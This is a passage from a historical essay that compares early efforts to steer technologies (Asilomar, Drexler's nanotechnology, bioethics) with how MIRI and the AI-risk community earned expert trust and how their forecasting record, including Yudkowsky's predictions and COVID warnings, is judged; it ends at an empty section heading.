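The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 had the standing that Szilard lacked. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The laboratory planned to put this recombinant DNA into living bacteria next. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought this was. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment.

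A simpler method soon allowed many laboratories to do such work. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a pause on certain experiments, and everyone complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). The conference then replaced the pause with safety rules graded by risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provided most of the research funding, made the rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily. Three of the five organisers later won Nobel prizes.

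This is good evidence that respected scientists can restrain their own field, but poor evidence that starting decades ahead works, because the experiments were already possible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, knew of nobody who had predicted the new method, and recalled that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away.

The dangers also turned out to be almost non-existent. The precautions may still have been sensible, since even a small chance of a cancer epidemic could justify some delay, but nobody knows whether they would have worked. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that the rules halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would then halve the problem if the organisms cause stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by a month if they destroy civilisation.

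The participants' motives were mixed. They tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not, and many wanted to prevent outsiders from regulating them. On the last night, a law professor described what might happen to scientists whose work hurt someone, which frightened the audience and helped them reach an agreement the next day. The organisers had excluded biological weapons and human genetic engineering from the discussion, and Berg and Baltimore thought the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions.

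The agreement did not end the controversy. The council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a pause but later dismissed it as "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. The rules improved general laboratory safety, and they fit Collingridge's advice because they were easy to correct. The NIH has revised them nearly thirty times, mostly relaxing them as evidence of safety accumulated.

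The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, later took a similar approach. It held an invitation-only conference, published the Asilomar AI Principles and then called for a temporary pause in AI research. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that it also adopted problematic aspects of the original model. It lacked one of the original's advantages, a funding agency that could make researchers comply.

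### Drexler and nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, attracted a large following and then lost control of the field. In a 1981 paper and a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed building things molecule by molecule. The book described "assemblers", machines that would be no bigger than proteins and could make almost anything. Drexler wrote about the dangers as well as the benefits, and co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote the technology. His technical textbook did not appear until 1992. That June he told a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore that nanotechnology could make manufacturing cleaner. Gore was enthusiastic, and in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, McCray (2005) credits Drexler and his allies with bringing the subject to policymakers' attention.

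Many scientists were hostile to Drexler, complaining that his visions drew attention, and possibly money, away from laboratory work. One critic called them "nanoreligion". Drexler was just as rude in return. MIT Technology Review described him joking from the podium that he had never been refused a federal grant because "I haven't applied for any", and savaging his critics.

In the mid-1990s Mihail Roco, another engineer, began promoting a research programme without the more extravagant claims. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and by 2004 federal agencies were spending almost $1 billion a year. The official definition of nanotechnology covered research on structures 1 to 100 nanometres across, so it included a great deal of chemistry and materials science. The main commercial products at the time were stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics.

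Drexler's supporters hoped that Congress would at least pay for a study of whether his kind of manufacturing was feasible. A 2003 bill included one, but the final law replaced it with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. The New Atlantis, which sympathised with Drexler, reported that an industry group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The same year, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley accused Drexler in print of having "scared our children". Yet Smalley acknowledged that *Engines of Creation* had led him to take an active interest in nanotechnology, according to Engineering & Science (2005). The Foresight Institute, which was not a neutral judge, thought he dismissed the dangers because he feared for the government's funding.

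The New Atlantis argued that politicians had funded the nanotechnology programme because they believed in Drexler's vision. A reader of the magazine called the story of chemists hijacking the programme a "futurists' fable" and thought the truth was more complicated. Assemblers may also be unworkable, in which case the chemists were right to spend the money on something else. Either way, public attention helped get nanotechnology onto the political agenda, but Drexler lacked the scientific standing to influence how the money was spent.

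### Muehlhauser's eight fields

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, examined Drexler's case and seven others for Open Philanthropy, which was funding research on AI risk and wanted to know how young fields grow. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that the obvious methods have mostly been tried and often work. An academic field can grow through conferences, fellowships and professorships, and a campaign can grow through student clubs and local meetings. But the fields differed greatly in who funded them and in how much outside events contributed to their growth.

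Muehlhauser's most encouraging case for the early-credibility strategy is bioethics. American doctors had long treated medical ethics as their own business but gave it little attention. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over research on patients raised questions that few doctors wanted to study, and theologians and philosophers took up the work full-time. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were already the experts, and they had a lasting effect on the law. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did, and the available textbooks were by bioethicists. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million from early funders had probably played a major part.

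The bioethicists' success depended on the doctors' neglect as well as their own preparation. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, medical societies in Europe kept their authority over ethics and negotiated with governments themselves, so bioethicists there remained second-tier advisers.

Neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, also had to wait for its opportunity. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938, and the economist Friedrich Hayek later persuaded supporters to spend decades cultivating academics and journalists. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, they were ready with an alternative to the prevailing economics. But Muehlhauser thought they may have succeeded mainly because their policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could pay to spread the ideas. A movement whose ideas would cost them money cannot expect the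 same help.

Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, grew as slowly as Drexler's nanotechnology. Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both had courted the public before doing much technical work and had disparaged scientists in the closest fields. Those scientists then worked to exclude them. He was very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful.

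### How far the comparison with AI goes

The successful groups all reached someone with power over the people they wanted to influence. Breit worked through journal editors, Berg through the NIH, and the bioethicists through courts and commissions. Preparation helped most when an outside event had already led these authorities to seek advice.

AI resembles each case in some ways but lacks conditions that helped or hindered the earlier groups.

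| Case | What AI shares with it | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Warnings before the technology existed; rival countries | Few enough laboratories and journals for one pact to cover |
| Asilomar | Unfamiliar dangers that are hard to estimate | A small field with one main public funder and little commercial pressure |
| Nanotechnology | Popular writing before much technical work; visions of both utopia and disaster | Serious doubt that the technology can work at all |
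| Bioethics | Outsiders taking up neglected questions | Practitioners who leave those questions to others |
| Neoliberalism | Decades of preparation | Proposals that reliably favour the richest companies |

The comparison with bioethics has changed since 2015, when Grace wrote that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI risk. AI companies now employ their own safety staff, so outside experts are in a position more like that of European bioethicists than American ones. In his study of the atomic bomb, Ord (2022) advised readers to treat its history "not as a map" but as an account of someone else's journey through nearby country.

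### The groups nobody wrote about

None of these cases was chosen at random. AI Impacts looked for efforts that matched Berger's description and listed only four. Three were by Szilard, and the fourth was a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic weapons. Muehlhauser chose fields that seemed similar to AI safety and had good histories. The writer Gwern's *'small groups' directory* deliberately collects groups that had surprisingly large effects.

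Historians are more likely to write about groups that succeeded, which creates survivorship bias. No one has the real numbers, but suppose that 1,000 small groups try to shape a technology and 20 succeed. If historians write about 18 of the successes and only 10 of the failures, 64 per cent of the groups in the historical record will have succeeded, compared with 2 per cent of all the groups that tried.

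The bias affects advice as well as success rates. Muehlhauser found that conferences and fellowships often work, but a field that paid for both and then disappeared may have left no history for him to read. Efforts to prevent disasters have a further problem, because a danger that someone averted can look just like one that never existed. Biologists could eventually test recombinant organisms to learn whether the danger had been real, but Szilard's contemporaries could not find out how the war would have gone if the carbon figure had been published.

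## How the community tried to earn the trust of experts

Paul Berg could pause a line of research because other biologists already respected him. The Singularity Institute started with no scientific reputation, so it had to build one if it wanted experts to listen.

Until 2017 the community got much more of its credibility from people whom outsiders already trusted than from results that outsiders could check, such as a theorem, a working product or a record of accurate forecasts. Borrowing credibility in this way is not dishonest, since most people cannot check a proof and have to rely on someone who can. But an endorsement is informative only if the endorser knows the subject and has looked at the work.

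### Readers, speakers and a university

In its early years the institute mainly wrote for the public, cultivated intellectuals and helped run the Singularity Summits. Its best recruiting tools were Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter story, which Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in late 2011, thought surprisingly good at attracting mathematicians and computer scientists. The essays also earned a kind of trust. Readers could check what Yudkowsky wrote about the jazz-playing accountant against their own judgement, but to trust his claims about superhuman machines, which they could not check, they had to assume that someone who was right about the accountant was probably right about the machines too.

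The Summits put the institute's staff on the same programme as famous people such as the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Muehlhauser also credited them with drawing in the philosopher David Chalmers, whose article on the singularity prompted an academic symposium. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to 26 papers about the article.

Praise from people who built AI was rarer. GiveWell (2011), a published exchange with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, contains one example. Moshe Looks, whom it describes as Google's lead developer of artificial general intelligence, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", however annoying it was to admit that he was right. Looks at least worked in the relevant field, but a single conference remark is weak support for a reputation.

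Oxford gave the cause more lasting respectability. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which was based there, published peer-reviewed papers and could more easily get the attention of academics, officials and journalists. The Singularity Institute could hire people without the usual qualifications and run projects that no philosophy department would. Muehlhauser and Bostrom both thought the two institutes complemented each other.

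The institute also considered using famous people's reputations to support work unrelated to AI. According to notes of a 2011 interview kept by Open Philanthropy, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognisable experts who would sort out the research on confusing everyday subjects such as diet. This could have been a good test of the community's supposed strengths, because outsiders could have compared the panel's conclusions with later evidence.

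### Karnofsky's test

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and met members of the community that year. He liked that they reasoned explicitly about why they believed things. By June 2010 he had written that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion" (GiveWell 2010). But he did not think the institute was a good place to give money.

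Karnofsky explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), which he posted on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. They often implied that they were unusually rational, and the institute was about to spin off CFAR. Karnofsky had looked for evidence of this rationality and found none compelling. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he pointed out that someone can write sensible essays on what makes a good basketball player without being good at basketball.

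Karnofsky wanted evidence of objectively impressive achievement: successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He quoted Yudkowsky's own warning against defining the rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". He was applying the idea of systematized winning to the people who had popularised it.

Karnofsky's request for some sign that the organisation's staff could do difficult things was reasonable, even though worldly success is a poor test of one person's judgement. He was advising donors on whether to trust the organisation with a task that nobody had ever done.

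The endorsements did not impress Karnofsky either. He thought that if the institute's claims were so important and its arguments so good, more eminent people should have publicly agreed with it. Supporters had mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil, but he could find no statement from either man endorsing the institute's specific views. After watching them speak at the Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with it. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

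Karnofsky also complained that the institute set few measurable goals and spent most of its time on things other than AI research. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, or 22 per cent of that year's budget. He worried most about the effect of believing oneself more rational than other people. A group confident of its superior rationality can blame outsiders for rejecting its arguments instead of improving or reconsidering them.

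Karnofsky also had a technical objection. He called software like Google Maps a "tool" because it scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. An "agent" would carry out whatever action scored highest. He thought a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent and could help people study safety, and he could not find a clear explanation of why the institute expected agents. He suspected that computer scientists ignored the institute because they had noticed some problem like this and had not bothered to explain it.

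### The institute's reply

Muehlhauser read a draft before Karnofsky posted it. He said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky put this comment at the top of the post and counted it significantly in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser joined the institute in September 2011 with no management experience. He solved most of its practical problems by reading what experts recommended and asking people who had faced the same ones. When he called the institute's official advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The institute consolidated its bank accounts, arranged for several people to check them, and won judgments against the two former employees who had taken money from it.

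One LessWrong reader worried that if the institute had missed advice found in any beginner's guide to running a charity, it might also be missing equally basic points when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another reader had seen several charities, including the Wikimedia Foundation, take years to learn the same lessons, and thought the institute's record was quite normal. That is a fair defence of an ordinary charity, but the institute's supporters had claimed that its staff reasoned better than most people.

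Muehlhauser admitted that the institute did not have impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He pointed out that the leading AI textbook spent three and a half pages on AI risk and friendly AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work. He also repeated that rationality predicts success only weakly. He thought the staff were more rational than most people, but that they, himself included, had often overestimated the difference. These answers may all have been true, but they did not help donors. If superior reasoning hardly shows up in results, outsiders can't see it and have no reason to pay for it.

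In response to the technical objection, Yudkowsky argued that an advanced tool would have many hidden dangers of its own, and that making it safe would take the same specialists as making an agent safe. He also doubted that experts had silently agreed on Karnofsky's idea. Many had told him the solution was obvious, but each had a different one. Kurzweil, for instance, wanted to merge people with machines.

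In 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, made technical research its main activity. According to an interview from Open Philanthropy (2013), its staff were arranging mathematics workshops, and Yudkowsky was next going to write up open problems in friendly AI as fast as he could, perhaps starting on Facebook. MIRI later published a research agenda, Agent Foundations, which included the problem of how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own. This was the gap that Yudkowsky had hoped to close in 2011. Publishing the problems let outsiders judge whether MIRI was making progress on them.

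### A book, a conference and a letter

Expert opinion shifted before MIRI had many results from this research. When Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before its publication in 2014, he thought Bostrom was making a very similar case to the one MIRI had made for years without much success, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook that Muehlhauser had mentioned, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem.

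An Oxford philosopher had got people to listen to arguments that a blogger could not. The book's clarity and its author's position probably helped, as did the timing. Excitement about deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, was growing rapidly, and as machines visibly became more capable, a warning about very capable ones sounded less strange.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with lawyers, economists and ethicists in Puerto Rico. Jesse Galef's *AI Conference* (2015) describes the aim as identifying research that would maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The organisers did not announce the meeting until it was over, and participants agreed not to reveal who had said what. This must have made it easier for researchers to discuss a subject that might embarrass them in front of colleagues. Elon Musk and all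 three founders of DeepMind attended.

An open letter on research priorities followed. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and its own researcher Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, and that more than 5,000 people signed, including influential researchers in universities and industry. News outlets around the world covered the letter, including the BBC, the Financial Times and Wired (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

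Musk, who helped found OpenAI later that year, gave $10 million for a research programme. In July the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000 to this round. AI researchers could now win grants for safety work without any connection to MIRI.

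This gave the community a lot of borrowed credibility. Fortune (2015) introduced the grants by asking what Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk had in common. None of the three was an AI researcher, and their fears were weak evidence that the danger was real. Russell's agreement was much stronger evidence. The letter was somewhere in between, because many of its signatories were experts but its wording was broad. Karnofsky did not regard it as a clear endorsement of the arguments in *Superintelligence*. Someone could sign it because they believed AI should be reliable and beneficial, without thinking that AI might kill everyone.

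The Future of Life Institute held a follow-up to its Puerto Rico meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which called the Puerto Rico meeting a "landmark" (CSER 2017), sent its three co-founders, including Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. Karnofsky had complained five years earlier about missing endorsements, but by then the subject had many.

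### What the experts' silence meant

On 6 September 2016 Karnofsky, by then the head of Open Philanthropy, announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. He gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if the experts on AI did not share MIRI's fears, they had good reasons and were too busy to explain them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and heard that their colleagues were mostly uninterested. Some did not want to discuss the subject because they feared other researchers would think them unserious. When *Superintelligence* appeared, his friends told him that many of its points were new to people in the field. The critics he read did not persuade him, and no AI researcher he came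 across made his argument about tools. Reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an outsider thinks MIRI's argument has an even chance of being sound. If experts have studied it, there is a 20 per cent chance that none will endorse it if it is sound and a 90 per cent chance if it is not. When none does, the probability that the argument is sound falls to

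(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

If no expert has studied the argument, none will endorse it whether it is sound or not, so the probability stays at 0.5. Learning that the experts had not studied it therefore removed Karnofsky's main reason for doubt, but did not by itself give him a reason to believe MIRI.

He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. He had once considered the early concern about AI a strange obsession, but now saw it as "genuine early insight and impact". He credited effective altruists, by which he meant the circle he had met in 2007, whose main writings were on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

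The institute had not passed the test Karnofsky set it in 2012, but he had partly changed the test. He no longer thought that people with impressive achievements were the best guides to unusual subjects, because they were often too busy to think about them. Reading history had also persuaded him that some people, such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, had been remarkably far-sighted through reasoning alone. He thought there were too many such cases for survivorship bias to be the whole explanation, but he had kept no systematic record of them. The community therefore still had a weak case for its general rationality, though it had a much better claim to have noticed one important problem early.

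Karnofsky did not think he had been foolish before. He had understood the arguments and discussed them at length, and he changed his mind as new evidence came in. He also said that his new views might be as wrong as the old ones, or worse.

Karnofsky's social life had changed too. One of his housemates was Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was now at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought this had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind. He may be right, but his approval in 2016 was less independent than his criticism had been in 2012.

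### What the reviewers found

MIRI announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy on the same day that Karnofsky published his change of mind. MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant in its history, but Open Philanthropy wrote that it had made the grant "despite our strong reservations" about the research.

Beckstead and Dewey, who had also moved from the Future of Humanity Institute, led the investigation. MIRI sent them five recent results that it considered particularly noteworthy. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. The advisers included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Christiano and Dewey assessed the fifth result from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's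 research agenda as a whole.

With one exception, the reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he had considered the subject longest and understood it best, but he had also collaborated with MIRI.

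MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, their verdict is weak evidence that the research was bad. But it would also mean that most competent outsiders could not see the value of MIRI's work, which is a serious handicap for a group trying to earn their trust.

Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave a smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and wanted more people, with more varied approaches, working on AI risk. It also thought MIRI deserved credit for having written in depth as early as 2001 about how to give AI the right values, a problem very few others were paying attention to at the time. MIRI had earned this credibility, since outsiders could check the dates on those writings.

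A year later the fifth result, logical induction, brought in more money. It concerns probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet worked out. Before calculating a distant digit of pi, for example, it seems reasonable to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 10 per cent, even though the digit is already fixed. Ordinary probability theory does not explain how to do this, because it treats reasoners as already knowing everything that follows from their assumptions. MIRI's method treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

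A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed this work very favourably. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2019), bringing the total across three grants to about $6.9 million.

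MIRI eventually earned some credibility through mathematics, but it still needed an eminent person to vouch for the result. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained unconvinced. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research on balance, and said only that it now saw a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

### Weirdness points

In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", which had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem and others afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, MIRI had discouraged some of the people best able to solve a problem it had done more than any other group to publicise.

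Peter Hurford, an effective altruist, had offered a remedy in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* (2014). He argued that people take someone less seriously if she holds strange opinions, and that one strange opinion makes the rest of her views seem strange. Someone who asks her friends to give half their income to MIRI, go vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will probably persuade them to do none of these things. Hurford advised choosing one such cause and being conventional about everything else, including clothes. He even suggested that effective altruists leave AI risk to MIRI and that 80,000 Hours say little about it. He admitted that he did not have strong evidence for any of this.

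Several readers disagreed. One argued that a radical idea first needs a few influential supporters, and that people like Musk and Tallinn judge ideas by their content and may even prefer someone with unorthodox views. Others pointed out that people can gain points, as Yudkowsky probably had by writing a very popular story. A more serious worry was that people who make their beliefs easier for others to accept may lose track of what is true. Hurford replied that he had meant the advice for ordinary people, who do not have a billionaire's freedom to be odd when they try to persuade their friends.

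The reception of *Superintelligence* supports both sides. People listened to Bostrom even though his central claim was at least as strange as anything Hurford had listed and he did not tone it down, so conventional opinions were not necessary. But he made the claim in careful academic prose and from a university post. The open letter went further towards respectability by not asking signatories to accept the most alarming claims. This allowed thousands of people to sign it, but it also meant that their signatures could not show that they accepted those claims.

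By 2022 Hurford thought readers had taken the post more seriously than he wanted. He wrote that effective altruism now had enough credibility to be weird, and that its weirdness had drawn attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. One reader said the idea had hurt her confidence. She had always been a little odd, and after joining the movement she began to feel that every odd thing she did made the world worse. She thought her loss of confidence had probably made her less likeable.

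Anna Salamon of CFAR approached the problem differently in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021). People managing public relations try to guess which words will upset others, especially journalists, and avoid them. Without a fixed standard, they can always find something else to fear and may end up saying very little. People protecting their reputation choose a standard, keep to it and try to be known for keeping to it. Salamon's example was the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones*, who always pay their debts. She predicted that people who thought in terms of honour would feel freer to speak.

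Salamon's distinction does not settle what to do when a true statement will frighten off the people a group needs. A group known for candour may lose listeners whom a more tactful one would have kept, and MIRI accepted that risk when it later began issuing blunt public warnings. But candour had also helped it. Muehlhauser's admission that many of the complaints were right raised Karnofsky's opinion of the institute at once, and in 2016 MIRI's staff gave a lot of time to a review they expected to go badly. A reputation for honesty gives outsiders good reason to think that people believe what they say, but outsiders still need to compare those beliefs with what happened to find out whether they are correct.

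## Whether the record of predictions justified that trust

Outsiders who cannot follow an argument about AI can still check whether the person making it has been right before. Members of the rationalist community often invite this check, saying that they worried about the coronavirus in February 2020 and about AI many years before most experts did. Their critics answer with a list of failed predictions, and each side has mostly picked its own examples.

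### How to score a forecaster

A forecast is most useful as evidence if the forecaster wrote it down, with a date and a probability, before anyone knew the answer. Otherwise people remember whichever vague remark turned out to fit. Someone also has to collect the misses as carefully as the hits, since a person who makes a hundred bold claims will get a few right by luck. Even a correct prediction deserves little credit if everyone else made it too.

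Forecasters also need to be calibrated, which means that events they call 70 per cent likely should happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough. In a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score takes account of both problems. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that an AI model will pass an exam, 60 per cent that a law will pass and 20 per cent that a company will fail, and only the first happens. Her score is the average of three squares:

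((0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 ≈ 0.14.

Lower scores are better. Answering "50 per cent" to everything gives a score of 0.25, and giving 99 per cent to something that does not happen gives 0.98, so overconfidence is heavily penalised.

Some people in and around the community do keep records like this. Alexander published lists of predictions for the coming year on his blog and scored them afterwards. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, chose two tasks in each of five areas, including video and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing the easier task in each area by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance of managing the harder one. She reviewed all ten in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026). She had already admitted that another of her forecasts,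 about the length of software tasks AI could complete, was too cautious. Yudkowsky has rarely put his main claims about AI in a form that anyone could score this way.

### Garfinkel's list

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". It began by declaring that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The post frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, thought that some of them trusted Yudkowsky more than his record justified.

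In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was clever and had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel did not dismiss the danger, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage.

The two clearest misses on his list are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably wipe out humanity unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was developing a programming language, Flare, for the purpose. According to its documentation, Flare would let programmers solve problems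 they could not realistically solve in any other language.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson about foom, Yudkowsky pictured a small team working in a basement, with some new insight and little computing power. Hanson thought he was underrating the importance of computing power and data, and developments since then have fit Hanson's view better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

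Garfinkel's remaining examples depend on how good one thinks certain arguments were. One of them uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that an agent whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some quantity. In 2016 Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning prominently in an introduction to AI risk. Critics objected that almost any behaviour maximises *something*, so one can infer very little from the theorem about what an advanced AI would do. Garfinkel agreed with the critics, but later said he might drop the example because other researchers had suggested a more charitable reading of what Yudkowsky meant.

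Garfinkel described the examples in his post as "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would make a better impression. After the discussion, he explained that a few years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the community's history. He came away thinking that at every stage of his career Yudkowsky had been acting on some dramatic and overconfident belief about technology. When he wrote the post, he used the examples that first came to mind. He had planned to call them Yudkowsky's main guiding predictions, but realised he could not defend this and did not want to spend time on a thorough count. He also conceded that the post had not done enough to support its conclusion about whom to trust.

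A reader of the LessWrong link-post to the essay asked why Garfinkel hadn't collected a fair sample if he knew his was biased. Others thought the oldest examples should not count at all. On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to regard anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One defender compared the nanotechnology prediction to a foolish school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then start an organisation to prevent it. He also thought the old prediction was relevant because the new one resembled it so closely. That seems right, though people learn from mistakes made at 20. The 2008 debate is harder to excuse this way, since Yudkowsky was nearly 30 and has not disowned it.

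The best reply came from an alignment researcher who accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident. The researcher argued that people who do pioneering work will make mistakes, and that most people with better records have never made a big claim that anyone could check. In the researcher's view, outsiders mainly need help deciding which ideas to take seriously, and Yudkowsky had been ahead of almost everyone in identifying them. The researcher thought outsiders should correct for his overconfidence but still give his general direction a lot of weight. Another commenter thought that he had been the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014.

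But funders need the probabilities as well as the direction. A second researcher used an example to show that a funder who shared Yudkowsky's concerns, but not his certainty, might make completely different grants. Suppose a foundation wants to stop an engineered pandemic from ending humanity. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, the foundation's work is worth half what it otherwise would be. If the chance is 99.99 per cent, the work matters in only one case out of 10,000.

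Garfinkel showed that Yudkowsky had sometimes been badly overconfident. He did not show how often, and Garfinkel's critics did not score the predictions in Yudkowsky's old writings either. Someone who originates ideas can deserve a hearing even if their probability estimates are unreliable. A fair sample of predictions matters most for judging those estimates.

### The coronavirus

At the end of February 2020, Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay named after the smoke-filled room in an experiment Yudkowsky had written about. It urged readers to prepare for the new coronavirus even if nobody around them seemed worried. American share prices had reached a record on 19 February, and on 29 February the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks. Most American states did not close their schools until the middle of March, so readers who took the advice had about two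 weeks to get ready.

Two weeks was useful, but the rationalists weren't alone in noticing. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 25 February, before Falkovich's essay came out, an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. The community looks far-sighted compared with the stock market and much of the public, but less so compared with the specialists who were already issuing warnings.

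In April 2020, Alexander looked back on those weeks in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction*. He blamed officials and journalists less for failing to predict the pandemic than for treating the absence of proof as a reason not to act, when even a 10 per cent chance of disaster was a good reason to prepare. Even superforecasters, people who have repeatedly done extremely well at predicting world events, had missed how quickly the virus would spread. On 20 February they gave only a 3 per cent chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, and the actual number was higher.

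If he was right, the community did well by acting on an uncertain danger, whereas many of its members had failed to act on an uncertain opportunity with bitcoin. That is closer to what the early-credibility strategy requires than a lucky guess would have been. But it is only one case, and the people who retell it tend to be those who prepared. A fair count would include members who were unconcerned, as well as any earlier epidemics that alarmed the community and then died out.

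### That AI would matter

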